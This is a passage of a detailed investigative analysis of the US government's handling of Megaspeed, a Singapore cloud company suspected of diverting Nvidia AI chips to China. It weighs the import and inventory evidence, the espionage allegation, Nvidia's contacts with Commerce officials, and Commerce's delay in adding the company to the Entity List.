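Neither tool requires a vote by the End-User Review Committee, but both depend on Commerce officials. The Treasury has its own sanctions list, which it can use to freeze assets under US jurisdiction. Some entries on that list also trigger export restrictions, but those mainly concern Russia's war in Ukraine, Belarus, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, drug trafficking and other organised crime. None of these categories obviously covers a Singapore company suspected of diverting AI chips to China, so Bessent could not easily have used his department's list to get round Lutnick.

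BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a whole country. It did this for Singapore in its rule of 19 November, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. The rule restricted the most important sales to Megaspeed four days before BIS listed the company.

### A year without additions

Axios's finding that Commerce had added no companies to the list in more than a year appears to be correct. Before Megaspeed's listing, the last additions took effect on 8 October 2025, 399 days before Axios published its story. They were 26 companies and three addresses in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Koren and Spicher independently confirmed that Commerce made no additions between then and 26 June 2026. By that date, the gap was already the longest since 2008.

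From 2018 to 2024, BIS added names every 35 days on average. At that pace, BIS would have made about 11 more rounds of additions before Megaspeed's. Koren and Spicher argue that such a list needs frequent updates because smuggling networks keep changing their names and intermediaries. For example, BIS listed Tenco Technology in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, then had to amend the entry in 2022 and 2024 after the company renamed itself.

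The committee was still doing some work in November 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) removed a Chinese entity from the list, a step that normally requires a unanimous vote. Koren and Spicher link the lack of additions to the trade truce, after which Commerce paused export control actions affecting China. But BIS also added no entities from Turkey or the Emirates, where it had found companies supplying Iran a month before the truce took effect.

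## What is Megaspeed suspected of, and how strong is the evidence?

US officials have been looking into two possible violations, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Weekly news roundup* (2025). Megaspeed may have moved Nvidia chips into China without a licence, or it may really be a Chinese company, in which case it would have needed a licence to receive them at all. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese customers, which was generally lawful at the time.

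The most important evidence of diversion is that trade records show Megaspeed importing about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly traced any of the uncatalogued chips to China.

### Origins and ownership

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split off this Singapore operation in 2023, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Alice Huang, who became Megaspeed's managing director, had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road.

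Megaspeed's purchases after the split would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary, but Nvidia decided it was now a Singaporean company. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner four days after the change of ownership, according to Thairath Online, a Thai news site. That is very little time to investigate a new owner, although Nvidia may have started its checks before the sale.

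On paper, Megaspeed belongs to a shell company owned by its Singaporean director. New York Times reporters who went to the shell company's address found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach him. Megaspeed's human resources manager said the Singaporean director was never in the office, most of the directors were based in China, and most of the clients were Chinese.

Nvidia's compliance team concluded that a company outside China wholly owned and operated Megaspeed, "with no China shareholders". That may be right about the shares, but the licence rule also covers companies headquartered in China, whoever owns them. Megaspeed might count as one if its directors ran it from Shanghai, so the manager's remarks are more damaging to Nvidia's position than they first appear.

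Others have questioned who owns Megaspeed. After studying trade and corporate records closely, the Washington nonprofit C4ADS (2026) said only that the company's network of ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) called Alice Huang the controlling shareholder, which is hard to reconcile with either the company's filings or Nvidia's account.

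### Alibaba's money and Inspur's servers

Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath Online. Press reports put its total assets at $33 million that year and about $3 billion in 2024. In October 2025, The New York Times could not establish where Megaspeed got the money for its chips.

Internal records that emerged in December 2026 explain much of the suspicion about Megaspeed. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, according to Reuters' *Megaspeed records uncover US$13bil in Nvidia deals involving Chinese firms* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, appears often in them. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Apex had agreements for computing capacity through 2028 and for systems based on Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips.

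The Alibaba unit's deposits came to $3.6 billion, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the unit paid them in full, they would have covered more than three-quarters of the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported by November 2025.

The deposits could be innocent, since a cloud company with little money of its own may ask a large customer to pay in advance, then buy the machines and rent them out. An agreement for capacity through 2028 fits that model, and Alibaba would have had no need to smuggle chips that it could use over the internet. But the deposits could also mean that Alibaba was the real buyer and Megaspeed only lent its name. The New York Times noted that serving customers in China remotely can be unlawful if done on behalf of a Chinese company. Deciding between these explanations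 would require evidence from the contracts of who controlled the machines.

The total of about $13.3 billion in these records combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, including about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times. It is therefore not the amount Megaspeed spent on chips. The same money could appear twice, once as Alibaba's deposit and again as the server order that the deposit paid for.

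Most of the hardware came from Aivres, a California server maker that also has a Chinese parent. That parent, Inspur, has been on the Entity List since 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is based in the United States. The internal records also include an $804 million order from an Inspur-linked supplier for systems using the GB300, a newer Blackwell product.

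Buying from Aivres is a reason to examine Megaspeed carefully, but other Chinese companies were also using this supply chain for offshore computing. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes a similar plan by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to use chips that a Southeast Asian firm, Aolani Cloud, would get from Aivres.

### How many chips did Megaspeed buy?

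Megaspeed did much of its buying through Speedmatrix, a subsidiary it set up in Malaysia in early 2024. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology worth nearly $2 billion, according to trade records obtained by The New York Times. One shipment in June 2024 contained $25.4 million of servers with H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia originally designed for China.

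Bloomberg's later analysis of customs records from both Malaysia and Indonesia found more, at least $4.6 billion of hardware containing at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip used for AI. Those figures run from Megaspeed's founding in 2023 to November 2025. According to press reports, Speedmatrix bought at least $4.8 billion of AI equipment between June 2024 and February 2026.

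Dividing Bloomberg's $4.6 billion by 136,000 chips gives about $34,000 per chip, including a share of the server around it. At that price, $4.8 billion would buy roughly 141,000 chips. Newer chips can cost much more. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips were said to be worth about $2.5 billion, or $69,000 each, and at that price $4.8 billion would buy only about 69,000. The higher estimate is probably closer because it is based on a count of Megaspeed's imports.

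All of these are purchases, which don't by themselves show that any chips were diverted. Customs records can show that a server reached Malaysia but not whether it stayed there, so a lawful cloud company of this size would have the same import records as a smuggler.

Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarised Bloomberg's investigation. The Biden administration's worldwide licence requirement was due to begin that day. The timing doesn't establish whether Megaspeed was smuggling, because a smuggler and any company building data centres in Malaysia would both have wanted to buy before the requirement began.

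### The chips nobody could account for

In September 2024, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. This worried officials because a company can show boxed chips to an inspector and ship them elsewhere later. The equipment could also have been boxed because of an ordinary delay, since large deliveries had started only that summer and a new data centre takes time to fit out. The same people said that US officials suspected some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

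Bloomberg reported a much more specific gap in December 2025. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks containing the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, according to a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is 50,000 fewer than the 136,000 imported, a difference worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price.

According to Cryptopolitan, more than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them when they visited the data centres. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, this is hard to reconcile with the count of 86,000, because there would not have been enough older chips to make up the rest. The 86,000 may have included chips in storage, or the two figures may come from different visits.

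An Nvidia official said the company had inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware there had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the whole difference. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said the GPUs its partners had shipped to Megaspeed "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again.

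The second statement is weaker than the first. If "substantially" meant 95%, about 6,800 chips would still be missing, more than in many known smuggling cases. Nvidia has not published a count needed to work out the real figure.

Nvidia's checks are still the best evidence in Megaspeed's favour. Its staff visited the facilities several times, including in October 2025, when they "found no evidence of diversion". Nvidia knows its own products and had good reason to avoid being caught making a false statement to the US government. But it also had a commercial interest in finding no diversion, and it described Megaspeed as "a small commercial cloud", which is odd given that Bloomberg identified the company as Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

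BIS has not published the results of its own end-use check, which it carried out in June 2025. Singaporean officers were present, which suggests that the check took place in Singapore, but most of the known shipments went to Malaysia. An interview and an office visit could have clarified who ran the company, but would not have accounted for 136,000 chips.

Chips could be missing from the count without being in China. Some could have been in transit or arrived after the inspection. Megaspeed could have lawfully sold some to another company in the region, and customs records sometimes contain errors or count the same goods twice. But chips could also have been diverted after inspectors counted them, so the total diverted could be higher than 50,000.

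Megaspeed's chips have since become harder to count reliably. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that in February 2026, Bridge Data Centres told lenders that Megaspeed would no longer occupy its Malaysian campus and that another company would take over the roughly 65 megawatts of power capacity reserved for Megaspeed. Any Megaspeed servers there would have had to be moved or transferred to a new owner, so failing to find its chips there today would not show that they had gone to China.

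Malaysia could provide better evidence. Its trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was working with customs to determine whether chips imported by Speedmatrix had since left the country, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reported. A year earlier, the ministry had found no clear evidence of violations.

Customs records cover only declared shipments. C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.3% of Megaspeed's known imports. The shipments show that the route was in use, but C4ADS discussed Megaspeed separately, as an example of opaque ownership.

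### The Shanghai data centre

Some of the most suggestive evidence is in China. Two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Trump had said he would not allow Blackwell exports to China, so the chips are unlikely to have arrived legally.

Bloomberg had found earlier hints of a Chinese project. In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed claimed to have built the largest cluster of any Nvidia cloud partner "in a specific area", without naming the place. Cryptopolitan reported that a Chinese company with the same branding as Megaspeed was advertising jobs near a Shanghai site working on restricted Nvidia GPUs.

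This connects Alice Huang to a place where restricted chips ended up. It does not establish that they came from Megaspeed's stock, because Chinese buyers could get Blackwell chips from other smugglers. Nvidia or US investigators could settle the matter by comparing the serial numbers in Shanghai with those of the servers shipped to Speedmatrix, and even one match would be stronger evidence than all the empty offices and unreachable directors.

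### Nvidia's "no sell" list

Nvidia says it blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, which matches the account of the Commerce and Justice Departments. A cautious company might stop selling to a customer under investigation without believing the customer had done anything wrong, so the block is not evidence of diversion.

The government's account makes Nvidia's later statements look incomplete. In October 2025, Nvidia told The New York Times that Megaspeed had not submitted new orders for months, but did not explain why. It also described the company as operating within US export rules. According to the government, Megaspeed had by then been on the "no sell" list for about four months, an obvious fact to mention.

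The block may not have stopped supplies, either. Megaspeed got most of its known hardware from Aivres, which could have already had stock or been filling earlier orders. The New York Times reported that advanced chips had stopped arriving by late July 2025, but Cryptopolitan reported that another batch of Blackwells came in November. The $4.8 billion reported for Speedmatrix includes purchases as late as February 2026. Witnesses have also given Congress conflicting accounts of the block.

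### How large would the diversion be?

Epoch AI, a research group, published the most recent detailed estimate of chip smuggling in April 2026. Epoch measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same work, because a newer chip can do as much as several older ones. It assumes that about 80% of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips were B200s, which would make the 50,000 equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

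| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing Megaspeed chips | To November 2025 | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| All smuggling to China, Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 only | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| All smuggling to China, ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
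| All smuggling to China, Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and all the figures come from Epoch AI's comparison. CNAS is a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and added an estimate for 2025.

If every missing chip had reached China, Megaspeed would account for about 11% of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate, and 17% of the smuggled computing power. The group thinks smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's AI computing power, so Megaspeed's share of the total would be around 5% or 6%. That would be a large share for one company, though not enough to explain China's supply of advanced chips.

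Epoch AI combined two methods to make its estimate. It added up publicly alleged diversions, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that only about a quarter of diverted computing power had been detected. It also estimated sales in China's grey market from the number of dealers and how much each sold.

The comparison is partly circular because the first calculation includes the allegation about the missing Megaspeed chips, which account for almost 40% of the computing power in the allegations it counts. However, Epoch AI's model allowed for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of these chips having gone to China, rather than assuming that all of them had.

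The largest case in the database is much better supported. US prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China. The scheme used a front company that prosecutors called "Company-1", which Epoch AI believes is not Megaspeed.

Epoch AI's smuggling figures cover only chips that physically entered China. If Alibaba used all of Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia over the internet, China would gain a great deal of computing power that those figures would not include.

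### The allegation about Alice Huang

US officials concluded that Alice Huang was working for China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, according to unnamed people cited by The New York Times. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises the Times report. The classified May memo contained a similar warning. The government has not released the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it consists of intercepted messages, an informant or inferences from her contacts.

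Her reported affair with Jensen Huang matters because an agent close to Nvidia's chief executive might have obtained scarce chips, confidential information or lenient treatment for Megaspeed. They knew each other by June 2024. A technology executive who was at a gathering in Taipei that month told The New York Times that she had told other executives there she could get Huang to come over, and that he soon arrived. A person close to Nvidia said Huang had already planned to attend.

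Megaspeed began receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips a few weeks later. No public evidence shows that Jensen Huang intervened to get them for her. The timing is suggestive, but many companies were buying Nvidia's chips then, and Megaspeed got its mainly through Aivres.

Beijing has denied the spying allegations, according to AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026). Alice Huang did not respond to The New York Times in 2025, before the allegation became public. Megaspeed says she left the company that year.

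The spying allegation is also separate from the suspicion of smuggling. She could have been an intelligence agent at a company that kept all its chips in Malaysia, or she could have helped smuggle chips for money without working for any government. Proof of either allegation would make the other more plausible, but prosecutors would still have to show where the chips went.

### Charges and Megaspeed's reply

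No charges or court filings in the US investigation of Megaspeed were public as of 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker. In their joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice referred to 17 defendants charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. They promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any.

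Singaporean police detained Alice Huang for questioning and restricted her travel, but by December 2025 she was out of custody and assisting them, according to Cryptopolitan. Reporter World's *Nvidia chip network* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that a man facing fraud charges in Singapore played a key role in Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* also reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Both cases are against individuals rather than Megaspeed, and neither establishes what happened to the 50,000 chips.

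Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, but its position has become less definite. In October 2025 it told The New York Times that it was "operating fully in compliance with all applicable laws". AFP reported that by November 2026 the company was investigating whether it had complied with the export controls.

Megaspeed also said that it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Because the lawyers work for Megaspeed, the result will be persuasive only if they publish serial numbers and locations that Nvidia and BIS can check. Most of the case for diversion will fail if the census finds all 136,000 chips; otherwise, investigators will at least know which ones to look for.

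## What happened to the Megaspeed case inside the government before November 2026?

BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and stopped late in 2025. Most press accounts say the Justice Department asked BIS to stop. Justice then led a criminal investigation, which was still open in December 2026. Meanwhile, officials from other parts of the government pressed Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

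The dispute about this period centres on Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who contacted Kessler and the BIS investigators a few months before the work stopped. Axios reported that Kessler halted the investigation after Nvidia intervened. If true, that would be far more damaging to Commerce than handing the case to prosecutors at their request.

### The BIS investigation

The Departments of Commerce and Justice say Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity through its own monitoring for chip diversion. They credit the investigation to Commerce "under Secretary Howard Lutnick", but Joe Biden was still president that year, so Lutnick inherited the case.

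Teter told lawmakers that in late 2024 US authorities asked Nvidia for records related to its customer Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). He did not say which authority had asked. He also described a review of whether hardware had reached the customer and destination named in the sales paperwork. In May 2025, BIS asked for a much broader set of sales records.

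Megaspeed made most of its known purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. If Teter is right about the earlier request, most of the hardware was bought after both Nvidia and the US government had reason to ask questions. BIS could have required suppliers to get a licence without waiting for a public listing, but no such order has come to light from either administration. Criticism of Lutnick usually starts with the autumn of 2025, but a restriction would have had much more effect in the spring of that year.

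BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out their end-use check at Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang. Both departments have confirmed this on the record. They call it an "enforcement action", although they mention no penalty, seizure or finding.

The date Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed is less certain. The two departments and Nvidia say it was June 2025. But Teter said he directed the company to block sales in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Nvidia also blocked Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Nvidia may have stopped some sales in June and extended the block in October, though the committee's summary doesn't describe two stages.

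The cutoff date matters because Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, approached the government in August. If the cutoff was in June, he was asking about a customer that Nvidia had already dropped. If it was in October, Nvidia was still willing to supply a company under federal investigation while he asked officials about the case.

Teter and Jensen Huang also disagree about when Huang learned of the block. Teter testified under oath that he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted the block, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). A day earlier, Huang had told the leaders of two House committees that he learned of it "quite a bit later".

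Whatever its date, the block may have been far from complete. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that Nvidia may not have mentioned the block to the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia, which could explain the reports of new chips arriving after June.

### Nvidia's lawyer contacts Kessler

Singapore was running its own investigation, and its police detained Alice Huang for questioning. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter learned by email in 2025 that Jensen Huang had met her and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss it. Two senior Nvidia executives, Jay Puri and Raymond Teh, also attended. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on".

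He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, probably within days, and soon afterwards raised what he called Nvidia's "strange issue" with Kessler. Kessler referred him to the relevant enforcement officials, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an "ongoing investigation".

Earlier press reports describe a similar sequence. Bloomberg reported that Teter called Kessler in late summer 2025 to find out whether BIS had been involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang, according to *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026). The New York Times reported that Teter emailed the BIS agents in August, writing that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026).

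Teter testified that he, Kessler and the investigators were in contact about Megaspeed, and that he went to Kessler first. This part of the story no longer depends on unnamed officials.

It is less clear what Kessler authorised. It is ordinary for a senior official to refer a caller to the staff handling a case, but "permission" suggests more, because Teter could use the word to make the agents think their boss wanted them to help. According to a Commerce official who spoke to the Times, Kessler answered the forwarded emails by telling the agents to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules. The Taiwanese outlet ShotNews (2026) reported that a Commerce official also denied that the senior official had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. Both statements come from Kessler's department, but the emails should still exist and could confirm them.

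Nvidia had legitimate reasons to talk to BIS, which had asked the company for records a few months earlier. But Teter had just spoken to Alice Huang, whom BIS agents had interviewed in June. Anything the investigators told him could have reached her, whether or not he meant to pass it on. By his account, they told him nothing useful.

Republican chairmen John Moolenaar and Brian Mast said that Nvidia approached the government "in response to Alice Huang's request for information" about Singapore's investigation (Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). Asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to do this as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said only that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Teter had not known about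 the affair.

Megaspeed told the Associated Press that Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025, ShotNews reported. In September, Singapore asked the United States for help with its investigation and later complained of receiving "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker, which cites The Washington Post. The complaint is surprising after the joint check in June. Singapore's request may have arrived while the case was moving between departments, or US officials may not have wanted to share intelligence about a suspected spy.

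### Why did BIS stop?

The investigators' work "came to a sudden halt" late in 2025, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The published accounts agree on little else about it.

According to Stanciuc's summary of the Times story, some officials thought Teter's contact breached procedure and feared that defence lawyers could later use it to attack the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

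Bloomberg also reported that the Justice Department eventually asked for a pause, but described an earlier change inside BIS. According to Yildirim, after Teter's call, staff faced limits on their investigation and had to send all requests for Nvidia through Kessler. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) pointed out that Commerce has not said who ordered these restrictions.

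The version most hostile to Kessler comes from Axios. Curi and Caputo wrote that he "abruptly stopped" the investigation after Nvidia intervened.

| Account | Why BIS stopped | What Kessler did | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, summarised by Stanciuc | Justice asked for a pause | Told agents to go by the book | Unnamed people, including a Commerce official |
| Bloomberg, summarised by Yildirim | Justice eventually asked for a pause | Received all staff requests for Nvidia after Teter's call | No named source |
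| Curi and Caputo | Kessler stopped the investigation | Ordered the halt | They credit The New York Times |
| Teter's testimony, summarised by the House Foreign Affairs Committee | Summary does not cover this | Sent Teter to enforcement officials | Teter, under oath |
| Department of Commerce and Department of Justice | No mention of a halt; Justice took the lead after the June check | No mention | Both departments, on the record |

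Axios's version is the weakest evidence about who gave the order, because it is a one-sentence summary of the Times's reporting. Curi and Caputo may have had a different Times story in mind, since they date it to Tuesday 10 November and the one Stanciuc describes appeared on Monday. More likely they condensed the sequence of events, since Commerce did stop working on the case and Kessler ran the bureau that stopped work.

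A request from Justice would not clear Kessler, though. If Teter's contact worried prosecutors, Kessler had helped cause the problem by sending him to the investigators. The limits on BIS staff could also have slowed the case before Justice asked for anything.

Those limits could have had an innocent purpose. After a company makes an irregular approach, sending all communication through one person can protect investigators from further pressure and leave a clear record. But Kessler was a strange choice, since he was the official Teter had called. A career lawyer or prosecutor would have been better placed to keep Nvidia away from the investigation.

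The joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice omits this whole period, going directly from the June check to Justice taking the lead "following this enforcement action". It gives no date for the handover, which could have happened several months later. Taiwan's Newtalk (2026) took the statement to show that the investigation had never been interrupted, but the departments neither confirmed nor denied a pause. They also did not mention Teter or Kessler.

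The Justice Department would probably have had to join the case anyway, because BIS can investigate export crimes but needs federal prosecutors to bring criminal charges. A transfer is therefore fairly normal. It is less normal for BIS to pause its own work, since its agents often stay on a case after prosecutors take charge. The Commerce and Justice departments now say they are "working together" on Megaspeed, so BIS may have resumed some of its work.

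A different explanation emerged in December, when CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported insiders' allegations that the department's leaders had obstructed chip-smuggling cases and that investigators had turned to the FBI. One source said that "cases died inside Commerce". If Megaspeed was one of those cases, some investigators may have wanted Justice to take it over. An agent could have gone to the FBI about obstruction, and prosecutors could then have asked BIS to pause. But the allegation concerns chip-smuggling cases in general, and its sources are unnamed.

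The best-supported account for now is that Teter approached Kessler and then the investigators, and that the Justice Department later took the lead. Reports of the request for a pause rely on unnamed sources, but two news organisations reported it separately. The evidence that Kessler ended the investigation himself is much weaker.

### Pressure on Commerce from autumn 2025

White House and intelligence officials began pressing Lutnick and his top advisers to act against Megaspeed in the autumn of 2025, according to Curi and Caputo's sources. BIS stopped investigating around the same time. The Justice Department took over the criminal case, but Entity List decisions stayed with the committee that Commerce chairs, so Lutnick and Kessler still controlled the part of the problem that these officials cared about.

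Trump may have heard concerns about Alice Huang as early as October 2025. Public Trust Tracker relays an account from unnamed sources that officials briefed him that month about Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman they presumed to be a spy. If the account is right, he knew of the concerns about seven months before the May memo. The first approval of action that Axios reported also came in May.

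This complicates the picture of Commerce as the only obstacle, because Trump could have ordered a listing himself during those seven months.

### The May memo

In May 2026, senior officials received a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. The memo, whose drafting Rubio had overseen, warned that the Nvidia chief "was in a close relationship with a Chinese spy", according to a New York Times report cited by Public Trust Tracker. The Times relied on several people briefed on the matter, and the government has not released the memo.

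One of Axios's sources said instead that the memo outlined the problems with Megaspeed. It could have covered both subjects. A warning about Jensen Huang's private life would mainly have concerned the White House and counterintelligence officials, while evidence about what Megaspeed did with its chips would have been directly relevant to whether Commerce should add the company to the Entity List.

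The timing was awkward because Trump was about to visit China. According to the Times, Rubio learned during a refuelling stop in Alaska that Jensen Huang would join the trip, and told the president about the intelligence. CNN reported the same account, citing one source. Asked on 9 November whether he had known at the time, Trump said, "No, I didn't hear about it then." His answer conflicts with both reports and is hard to reconcile with the alleged briefing in October 2025.

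Even if Rubio told Trump about the relationship on the way to China, that would not show that Trump received the memo or how much he heard about Megaspeed or suspected diversion.

Curi and Caputo reported that Lutnick was among those who received the memo before the trip. One of their sources said he was personally handed a copy. Commerce has not publicly confirmed this, and the joint statement in November did not mention the memo, so the claim that Lutnick saw it still depends on unnamed officials. Receiving it would not prove that he read it, although one would expect a cabinet secretary to read a classified warning about the head of Nvidia just before a trip to China.

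Critics use the memo to argue that Lutnick cannot have been sincere on 5 November, when he reportedly said he did not know why Megaspeed was not on the list. They could make much the same argument without it, because his department had been investigating the company since before he took office, and the joint statement credits him with the results. It is hard to see how Lutnick could have been unaware of Megaspeed, even if he did not know about the intelligence on Alice Huang.

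That month, while Jensen Huang was in Beijing, Alice Huang approached a group of Nvidia employees and asked for a job in government affairs in China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. She did not get it. If she approached them in person, Singapore's travel restrictions no longer kept her out of China, where US and Singaporean investigators would have had great difficulty questioning her.

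At the meeting after the memo circulated, Lutnick and Kessler reportedly refused to act when Bessent and others pressed them. No published account describes either man arguing that a listing would interfere with the criminal investigation. Hostile sources might have left out a good argument, but the joint statement would have been an obvious place for Commerce to make it, since the Justice Department could have backed it up there.

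### Did the criminal investigation prevent a blacklisting?

A listing does not legally require proof of a crime. The Justice Department has no seat on the End-User Review Committee, so it could ask the members to wait but could not vote against a listing.

The Times and Bloomberg reported a pause in BIS's investigation. Neither account, as summarised by Stanciuc and Yildirim, extends the pause to the Entity List.

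Prosecutors can still have good reasons to want a listing delayed. A public notice can alert suspects, who may then destroy records or move goods. It can also reveal some of the evidence or make witnesses less willing to cooperate. Sometimes investigators want a suspected smuggler to keep buying so they can follow the shipments.

Most of these reasons look weak in this case. Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025, when BIS agents visited and interviewed its chief executive, so a listing would hardly have tipped it off. BIS also gives only brief public reasons for a listing, so it would not have had to publish the evidence. Following new shipments would have been a better reason to wait, if Megaspeed was still buying chips and somebody was tracking them.

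The pause could also have delayed a listing for practical reasons. The BIS agents who knew the case best would probably have helped prepare the facts for it. If Justice had told them to stop all work on Megaspeed, their colleagues might have hesitated to use their files. That could explain a delay of weeks or a few months while lawyers sorted out what BIS could use, but it is a less convincing explanation for a delay of most of a year.

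BIS has blacklisted a company during a criminal investigation before. It put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016, a year before ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally exporting American technology to Iran. That case doesn't show that prosecutors would have agreed to a listing of Megaspeed in 2025.

It eventually did the same with Megaspeed. *Nvidia Inquiry Turns to Commerce* (Barber, 2026) notes that BIS listed the company on 23 November 2026, nearly a year and a half after the check in Singapore. The criminal investigation was still open. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness by 2 December, and EconoTimes described the US and Singaporean investigations as active on 7 December. If prosecutors ever objected to a listing, they had either withdrawn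 the objection by November or failed to stop the listing.

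## Why might Commerce have held back, and was it right to?

Commerce has not publicly explained why it left Megaspeed off the Entity List for so long. Axios's unnamed sources say Lutnick feared a trade war with China. His record suggests other reasons that may also have contributed: he favoured selling China older chips, he was friendly with Nvidia's chief executive, and he may have believed that Trump did not want a listing.

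### Fear of breaking the trade truce

China can seriously damage American industry by withholding rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic goods. It supplies about 90% of the world's total. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) described how Beijing stopped exporting them that year in retaliation for Trump's tariffs and made exporters apply for licences, which brought parts of American and European industry to a halt. Washington later agreed to scale back its new controls on chip design software and aircraft parts. Officials said they needed such deals to get magnets for carmakers and the defence industry.

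Lutnick's own department helped start the next round when BIS issued the affiliates rule in September 2025. China retaliated. In October it greatly widened its rare earth controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The trade truce ended that round, but Lutnick had seen how quickly an export control could backfire. The Megaspeed case is only partly comparable, because the affiliates rule affected an estimated 20,000 companies in China, while the November listing named seven in Southeast Asia.

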